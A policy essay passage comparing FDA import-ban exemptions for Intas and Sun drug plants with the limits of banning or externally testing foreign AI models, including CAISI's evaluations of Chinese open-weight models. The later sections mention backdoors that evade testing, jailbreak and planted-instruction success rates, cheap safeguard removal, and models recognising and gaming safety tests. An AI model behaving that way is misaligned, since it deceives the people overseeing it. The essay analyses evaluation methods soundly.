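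### The FDA's defense

The FDA grants exemptions because shortages also harm patients. In 2010 more than 200 critical medicines were in short supply, including cancer drugs and the drugs on hospital crash carts. The agency's enforcement had made the shortages worse by forcing some production lines to close temporarily. Congress blamed the FDA and began requiring it to report each year on what it was doing about shortages, but the agency cannot order a company to make an unprofitable drug.

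Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug center for more than two decades, told ProPublica that exemptions were "a practical approach". Without them, she said, the FDA might have had to turn to a manufacturer it knew nothing about. Officials also argued that the extra testing and outside review made exempted drugs very unlikely to be unsafe or ineffective. An exempted batch may get more checks than an ordinary batch from a plant the FDA has not visited for four years. The agency withdraws exemptions when supply recovers, as it did for nine of the 14 drugs at Halol.

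The defense makes a persuasive case for some exemptions but a weaker one for the safeguards. In 2019 inspectors found that Halol employees could edit microbiological test results without oversight. An independent reviewer can catch some of this, but the manufacturer hires the reviewer, as the polluting plants in Gujarat hired their auditors. The FDA did not routinely test exempted drugs itself. Woodcock said testing was expensive, but acknowledged that it "would have enhanced our confidence".

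Shortages are also hard to predict. *Drug Supply Shortages* (Lyons, 2026) summarizes a study of reported disruptions to American drug supplies from 2017 to 2021. Purchases fell by at least a third within six months after only 13.7 percent of the reports, compared with 4.1 percent for similar drugs with no reported disruption. A ban on a leading supplier is more serious than a typical disruption, so these figures do not show that most exemptions were unnecessary. But Intas says the FDA found other suppliers for some of its exempted drugs, so it never shipped them.

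### Intas and the cisplatin shortage

Cisplatin and carboplatin are old, cheap chemotherapy drugs. In late 2022 one Intas plant near Ahmedabad supplied more than half of the generic cisplatin and carboplatin in the United States, according to KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics*. FDA inspectors arrived on November 22 and found hundreds of trash bags full of shredded documents. Workers had also poured acid on some test records.

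Intas then shut down the plant voluntarily, months before any import alert. The head of the FDA's drug center later criticized the company for not contacting the agency first, as reported in Citeline's *US FDA's Cavazzoni Criticizes Plant Shutdown That Triggered Serious Cisplatin Shortage*. Pfizer and Fresenius Kabi made more carboplatin, but not enough. In a survey of academic cancer centers released in June 2023, 93 percent were short of carboplatin and 70 percent were short of cisplatin. One practice in Virginia gave some patients with uterine cancer 60 percent of the best dose. A bottle of carboplatin that normally cost $30 sold for $345 on the gray market.

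In early June the FDA allowed cisplatin imports from China and let Intas resume exporting both drugs if an independent reviewer certified each batch. In a letter to Intas that month, the agency put the plant under an import alert but exempted 25 drugs. Intas received more than 50 exemptions across this plant and a second banned one.

*Real-world impact of the platinum chemotherapy shortage on US patients* (Reibel, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 11,797 adults with advanced cancer. The share of those starting treatment who received one of the two drugs fell from 72.9 percent in June 2022 to 57.8 percent a year later, at the worst of the shortage. Over the whole shortage, the drop was 2.7 percentage points. *Generic platinum chemotherapy shortages did not increase deaths* (Raeke, 2024) reports the researchers' estimate that this affected about 1,000 patients nationwide. Death rates did not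 rise over a typical follow-up of 7.6 months, probably because doctors had effective alternatives.

The shortage was therefore real, but it did less measurable harm than doctors had feared. The study leaves out patients with curable cancers, who had priority for the drugs but sometimes received reduced doses. It also covers months in which exempted and Chinese drugs were relieving the shortage, so it can't show what would have happened if the FDA had blocked every Intas drug.

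### What Congress and the FDA have done since

In September 2025, Senators Scott and Gillibrand, who lead the Senate Special Committee on Aging, asked the FDA to explain the exemptions (Scott and Gillibrand, 2025). They requested a complete list and each exempted drug's market share, according to ProPublica. The FDA had first mentioned the practice to Congress in 2024, in one footnote of a 25-page report. The senators later published a report recommending that the FDA tell hospitals and other large buyers about exemptions and test more generic drugs.

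In May 2026 the largest American drug distributors confirmed that they buy and distribute exempted drugs, according to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Chairman Rick Scott, Ranking Member Kirsten Gillibrand Press Nation’s Largest Pharmaceutical Distributors*.

Scott and Gillibrand also introduced the Clear Labels Act, which would put a drug's place of manufacture on its label. The original version required a code identifying the factory, so that anyone could look up the factory's record. *A Clear Watering Down* (Roy, 2026) reports that by September senators had removed the code and given companies five years to comply instead of as little as one. People familiar with the talks said lawmakers worried about prices and about revealing exactly where vital medicines are made.

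FDA Commissioner Makary, to whom the senators had addressed their questions, resigned in May 2026. In December the government named the second acting commissioner since his resignation, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026).

The FDA has continued to act against Intas. In *Warning Letter 320-26-57* (2026), it told the company that an employee at a third plant had asked a software vendor to change electronic production records, and that the changes did not appear in the audit trail. The FDA threatened to block the plant's drugs, but also asked Intas to call its drug shortage staff before doing anything that might disrupt supply. The request is sensible after 2023, but it also reminds a large supplier how much the FDA needs its drugs.

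### When compliance pays

A company that cares only about money will follow the rules if

*C* < *p* × *q* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of compliance, *p* is the chance that inspectors detect a violation, *q* is the chance that the regulator then applies the penalty, and *L* is what the penalty costs the company.

Suppose a factory needs $10 million of repairs. If the company skips the repairs, inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing, and the regulator bans the factory in 80 percent of the cases they detect. A full ban would cost the company $40 million in profit. The table shows what happens if the regulator exempts the drugs that earn three-quarters of that profit.

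| Penalty | Chance of detection | Loss if penalized | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 50% | $40 million | $16 million | Repair |
| Ban with exemptions | 50% | $10 million | $4 million | Skip repairs |
| Ban with exemptions | 100% | $10 million | $8 million | Skip repairs |
| Ban with exemptions, plus a $20 million fine | 50% | $30 million | $12 million | Repair |

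With exemptions this large, the repairs would not be worthwhile for the company even if inspections were perfect. Skipping them is cheaper whenever the company thinks it has more than a 50 percent chance of getting an exemption.

Thakur, the Ranbaxy whistleblower, told the senators in June 2026 that exemptions let manufacturers treat the risk of being caught as a cost of doing business. He also noted that quality problems were the leading cause of drug shortages, accounting for 46 percent in 2022. An exemption may therefore prevent one shortage while making later ones more likely. A company can also improve its chance of an exemption by gaining market share. If it saves money on quality and undercuts its competitors until they leave the market, the FDA will find the company harder to ban.

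Sun had another reason not to fear a ban at Halol. The plant's American sales were about 3 percent of the company's annual sales, according to Citeline's *Sun Grapples With Impact Of Halol FDA Import Alert*, and the exemptions protected some of those sales.

Real companies also worry about lawsuits, their reputation and their share price, and some managers want to make good medicine. Bans with exemptions have been of some use. Most of the factories on ProPublica's list are no longer banned, and the FDA lifts a ban only after a factory makes the necessary repairs. Nobody has shown whether those factories took longer to make repairs than factories banned without exemptions.

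### Who could afford to ban a foreign AI model

A regulator that threatens to exclude an AI developer for refusing an audit faces the same problem if its citizens depend on the developer's models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Three companies are too few to establish how much of the economy depends on Chinese models, and the chairs were arguing for restrictions.

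Dependence on American developers is probably much wider. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Even if every American were a user, more than two-thirds of users would live in other countries. Many of these people could easily stop using OpenAI's models, but a company that has built its customer service on the models could not.

The United States would lose the least from banning a foreign model, because it has several leading developers of its own. But a ban on a Chinese open-weight model would mostly hurt its American users, since its developer may have no American sales to lose. In that case, giving those users a year to switch would barely weaken deterrence.

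The European Union could probably manage without any one American developer, since Europeans could switch to another or to Mistral. It would have much more trouble if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused the same audit. India could replace an American model with a Chinese one, but the Chinese developer might refuse auditors too. The FDA made a similar substitution when it used cisplatin from China to relieve the shortage that began at an Indian plant.

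Italy has shown that a medium-sized country can go without a leading AI product for a short time. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, until OpenAI changed its privacy practices and restored the service. But ChatGPT was only four months old when the order came, and few Italian businesses had built anything on it. The same order today would disrupt far more work, so the regulator would face much stronger pressure to grant exemptions.

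### Replacing a model and replacing a drug

One reply is that AI models are much easier to replace than sterile injectables. To make more cisplatin, a drug company needs a suitable sterile production line, and the FDA must approve changes to it. A business that pays for access to one model can often switch to a competitor's within days. It can also download another developer's open-weight model without waiting for anyone to expand production.

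This answer works for most chatbots and office software, but connecting a new model may be the easiest part of replacing one. Suppose a European hospital group uses an American model to summarize patients' records. Its programmers could connect a different model in a week, but its doctors might then need four months to compare several thousand summaries and make sure the new model does not leave out allergies. A company that has retrained an open-weight model on its own data would also have to retrain the replacement.

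Competitors also need enough computing power to take on the extra customers. If a banned developer handled 40 percent of a country's AI use and the other developers could each expand by 10 percent at short notice, together they could take on only 6 of the missing 40 percentage points. Similarly, in the cisplatin shortage, other manufacturers could not replace a plant that supplied more than half of the market. But AI chips are more flexible than a sterile production line. A cloud provider that had rented chips to the banned developer could rent them to its competitors, unless the developer still needed them for customers in other countries.

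An AI regulator would sometimes need exemptions, but it should usually be able to end them within months. By contrast, five of the drugs from the Halol factory were still exempt after two and a half years.

### Keeping the penalty credible

A regulator can ban a product more easily if its users already have an alternative. During the cisplatin shortage, two University of Chicago doctors proposed a national reserve of generic drugs. For AI, a government could require hospitals, power companies and other essential services to keep a second model tested and ready. The second model should come from a different developer and should not be a modified version of the first. Otherwise, one refused audit could make both unusable.

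Having other suppliers does not prevent a shortage if they are too small. According to USP, which sets standards for medicines, an Intas plant that received a warning letter in November 2023 made 94 products and was not the only supplier of any of them. The FDA still exempted several of these products from the import ban. An AI regulator should therefore ask essential services to practice switching to a second developer, perhaps for one day every three months, to see whether it can handle the work.

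A public list of exemptions would also help. It could name each exempted model, who may use it, why, and when the exemption ends. Customers could then look for a replacement, and competitors would know there was demand for one. Woodcock feared that publicity about exempted drugs would cause "some kind of frenzy", and patients who stop taking a medicine can be seriously harmed. Hospitals may also hoard a drug if they expect a shortage. Both dangers are smaller with AI, since nobody can hoard answers from an online model. Customers might rush to download an open-weight model before a ban, but the developer could not have prevented copying anyway.

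The regulator could also limit exemptions to existing customers. If a developer refused an audit in March, a hospital that already used its model could keep using it until September, but no new customer could sign up. The hospital would have time to test a replacement, while the developer would lose new sales immediately and its remaining sales six months later.

A fine does not deprive anyone of the product. In the table above, a $20 million fine restored the incentive to make repairs even though most of the drugs remained on sale. The fine must be large enough, and the regulator must be able to collect it. A foreign developer with no local assets could refuse to pay, so the regulator could require a deposit before granting an exemption.

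Another option is to leave existing models on sale but refuse new ones until the developer admits auditors. The FDA can similarly withhold approval of new drugs from a factory, and it told Intas in March 2026 that it might do so. But it often approved drugs from companies with bad records. Sun received more than 250 approvals after it began to accumulate violations in the late 2000s. Woodcock said the FDA feared lawsuits if it refused approvals because of past behavior, so an AI law should explicitly grant the power to refuse new models.

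A freeze on new models would probably work better than a freeze on new drugs. Cisplatin is as useful today as when the FDA approved it in 1978, but leading developers release new models every few months. A developer under a freeze could keep its customers for a while, but after a year its model would be behind its competitors' latest ones, and fewer customers would need an exemption if the regulator then imposed a ban.

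## Testing the product instead of the factory

A government that cannot get inspectors into a foreign factory can still buy the drugs made there and test them. It does not need the manufacturer's consent or visas for inspectors, and forged factory records cannot affect the test results.

### What a laboratory can find in a tablet

A laboratory can measure how much active ingredient a tablet contains and check it for impurities. It can also put the tablet in warm fluid and time how quickly the drug dissolves, because a tablet with the right dose may still release it too fast or too slowly. But chemists tend to find only the impurities they test for. The contaminant found in Chinese heparin in 2008 resembled real heparin closely enough to pass the standard tests of the time.

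Laboratories also have to choose which tablets to test. If 1 percent of the tablets are bad, a sample of 100 will often include none of them, even when they are scattered at random. The laboratory would have to test 299 tablets to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad one.

Defects often cluster by batch, because a dirty tank can spoil a whole batch. Suppose each batch has a one in a hundred chance of being bad. A buyer who tests 100 tablets from a single batch has a 99 percent chance of picking a good batch and learning nothing about the bad ones. If the buyer instead tests one tablet from each of 100 batches, the chance of hitting at least one bad batch rises to 63 percent. Either way, the buyer learns little about the batch the factory will make next month, after a filter has worn out or a supplier has changed.

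### The Pentagon's tests

The FDA does not regularly test ingredients or finished drugs, according to The Business Standard's *The Pentagon wants to root out shoddy drugs*, a Bloomberg investigation from late 2023. Woodcock, then one of the agency's most senior officials, explained that "you cannot test products into compliance." The European Union has a network of 70 laboratories that sample medicines before and after release. Woodcock replied that European regulators also rely on inspections, but she accepted that tests might push some manufacturers to make sure their products at least pass.

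In August 2023 the Defense Department chose Valisure, a small private laboratory in Connecticut, to test a dozen drugs, each from several manufacturers. Valisure got its samples from distributors, so the manufacturers could not pick them. It measured doses and looked for contaminants, and an outside panel of experts turned the results into quality scores.

Within about a month the laboratory had flagged some generic versions of tacrolimus, a drug that stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, including one made by Intas. That September, after more than a decade of study, the FDA announced that the Intas version was not equivalent to the brand-name drug, but it let the company keep selling it. Valisure's co-founder, Adam Clark-Joseph (2026), has since told senators that independent testing can reach in weeks a conclusion that otherwise takes years. The laboratory's early results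 covered only a few drugs, so they cannot show how common bad generics are. In late 2023 the Pentagon moved the project to its medical university, which planned to add dozens of drugs over the next two years.

FDA officials tried to stop the Pentagon study. They had quarreled with Valisure since 2019, when the laboratory reported a probable carcinogen in the heartburn drug Zantac. The FDA's tests also found unsafe levels, but the agency said Valisure's method had inflated the laboratory's results. The agency sent inspectors to Valisure in 2021 and later criticized the laboratory for not documenting that its results were accurate and repeatable. Sound methods matter because a false alarm can frighten patients into stopping a medicine they need. But the FDA was judging tests that might embarrass it. It also reached the same basic conclusion as Valisure about both Zantac and the Intas tacrolimus,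 so it had good reason to follow up the laboratory's warnings.

### Comparing side effects

Researchers can also judge drugs by what happens to the people who take them. ProPublica found more than 8,000 reports of side effects and other complaints about drugs that the FDA had exempted from import bans. Some of the reports predate the bans, and the count means little without a comparison.

Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, compared generics made in the United States with equivalent ones made in emerging economies. They matched 2,443 drugs, and 93 percent of those from emerging economies came from India, according to the Kelley School of Business, where one of the researchers works. They counted reports to the FDA of the most serious outcomes, including hospitalization, disability and death. Bloomberg Law's *India Pharma Group Blasts Study Linking Drugs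 to Safety Risk* (2025) reports that Indian generics sold between 2009 and 2018 were associated with a 54 percent greater risk of these outcomes.

The main difficulty was finding out where each drug was made. Ball (2025), a co-author, told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that it is nearly impossible to study why a drug is low quality without that information.

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, an industry group, replied that reports of side effects do not prove the drug caused them, according to ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes ‘ill-researched’ US study linking Indian generics* (2025). That is true, and matching the drugs does not guarantee that the patients were alike. For example, Indian generics might go more often to people who were already sicker.

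However, the gap came mainly from older drugs. If doctors were just quicker to report problems with Indian products, newer drugs would probably show a similar gap. Gray thinks that as drugs age and get cheaper, competition to hold down costs can damage quality. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India* also quotes him as saying that there are good manufacturers in India and bad ones in the United States. A national average would therefore be a poor reason to ban a particular plant, though it could help the FDA decide where to send inspectors. Regulators also get this kind of evidence only after patients have been hurt.

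### Making buyers test

Thakur wants the law to require testing of drugs from countries where inspectors have repeatedly found data fraud and violations of good manufacturing practice. To limit the cost, testers could take random samples or concentrate on risky products such as injectables. The buyer, such as the Pentagon or a pharmacy benefit manager, would do the testing. Pharmacy benefit managers decide which drugs American health plans cover, and a drug would have to pass to get on a plan's list.

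Thakur accepts that testing would cost money, but argues that it would give the United States an independent measure of whether foreign inspections work, which it now lacks. If tablets from plants with good grades failed as often as tablets from plants with bad ones, the grades would be worth little. Testing could stop once the results had restored confidence in the manufacturers' own quality control. Thakur opposes giving the public red, yellow and green ratings, because patients usually cannot choose which manufacturer's version they get.

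The weak point is the choice of tester. In the same testimony, Thakur blames pharmacy benefit managers for forcing prices so low that manufacturers cut corners. A company that profits from cheap drugs may not look very hard for faults in them, so somebody would have to repeat some of its tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Thakur also wants buyers to confirm that each drug works in the body like the brand-name version. That normally requires measuring the drug in volunteers' blood, which nobody could do for every batch.

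### Identical copies

Testers of an open-weight model do not need to choose which copies to test, because every unmodified copy of a release is the same. They can download one and test it without the developer's consent or knowledge.

Auditors testing an AI model sample requests instead of tablets, and a small sample can still miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 requests. A test with 100 requests will miss the behavior 99 percent of the time, while a test with 30,000 will catch it about 95 percent of the time. Testing 30,000 tablets from a batch would be impractical, but a computer can send 30,000 requests to a model and sort the answers.

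Running more tests does little to find a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that no tester thinks of, the model could pass tests on a million ordinary requests. An article in Just Security lists backdoors among the things government testing standards could measure. Testers can measure how a model responds to the triggers they try, but they can't certify from those results that there are no others.

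### What CAISI found

CAISI, the small federal body that also tests American models, has published a series of evaluations of Chinese ones. It did the last evaluation in the table with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A jailbreak is a request worded to get around a model's refusals, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a security flaw.

| Model | Published | Ability | Safeguards and behavior |
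|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1 | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests; US models, 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on V3.1 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the best US models | – |
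| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | July 2026 | Similar to a US model released six months earlier | Never refused in 10 tasks that involved building exploits |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average; best US models, 28.5 | Did not refuse to attempt cyberattacks |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the clearest example of the method. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, installed them on CAISI's own cloud servers and used the settings that Z.ai recommends. They first reproduced the company's published scores on two public tests, to avoid mistaking a faulty installation for a weak model. Then they ran their own tests, some private.

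Private tests matter because a model may have seen the questions of a public test during training, and because developers can choose which scores to publish. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months before. CAISI (2026) tested the model without visiting DeepSeek and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. The gap was wider on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not have picked only the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

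To combine the tests, CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It assumes that the chance *p* of a model solving a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the difficulty of the task. It estimates both from all the results together and converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, which means about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

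One objection to these evaluations is that CAISI is part of a government that promotes its own country's industry. When CAISI published the first one, the Commerce Secretary said in the announcement that "American AI dominates". But some of its later findings favored the Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less, while in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. The first evaluation also found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material it was working on, but a later one found that published attacks of this kind never succeeded against GLM-5.2.

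Other testers can also check the results, because they can download the same weights. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on its own narrow cyber tasks, which matches CAISI's finding. But people outside these bodies cannot repeat the private tests.

Small differences in score deserve less trust. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on a test of exploit building in CAISI's July 8 assessment and 24 percent in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later. The language of the questions can matter more. If CAISI had tested Kimi K2 Thinking only in English, it would have concluded that the model was relatively uncensored.

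UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI had published the weights. They ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model completed a whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so it might do worse against a real company.

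Later tests covered GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Irregular also found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Barry measured the gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as an American model from five months earlier. The size of the gap depends on the test, but all this evidence came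 from outside Z.ai.

### Testing American models from abroad

Testing from outside works better for American regulators than for European or Indian ones, because the leading American models are closed. An Indian regulator can buy access like any other customer, but the developer can see the account, close it, or change the model between tests.

The regulator would also be testing the model with its filters on. When CAISI measured what American models could do, it used versions that ordinary customers cannot get, with the filters switched off. A customer who asks for an exploit and is refused learns something about the filter but little about what a thief could do with the weights. The Indian regulator would need the developer's cooperation to measure that.

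Chinese developers could become harder to test too. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

### What stays out of sight

Even with open weights, outsiders can test only what the developer has released. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The delay was sensible, but it meant the company had a model with strong hacking abilities before outsiders could download it. Another developer might use such a model internally for a year and never announce it.

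Testing a released model also doesn't show how well the company guards its unreleased ones, what its own tests found, or which accidents it kept quiet about. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Only people with access to its records or staff could find out.

Testers also cannot read a model's training history from its answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. A strong resemblance is grounds for suspicion, but a model can also pick up another's habits from the AI-written text now common on the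 internet. Training files and account records would be much better evidence. According to the House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, which nobody could have learned by testing the Chinese models alone.

Test results also go out of date when somebody changes the model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai attributing every improvement to further training. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 therefore did not describe the model that Z.ai announced five weeks later. According to the House committees, anyone can also strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed. A regulator worried about criminals should test the model without its safeguards, since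 criminals will remove them.

Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported this of Chinese models in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

Finally, tests of a published model come late. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the release, when CAISI could still warn users and hosts of a bad result but could not recall copies already downloaded. To learn of a danger before release, a foreign government would need the developer to give its testers early access to the model.
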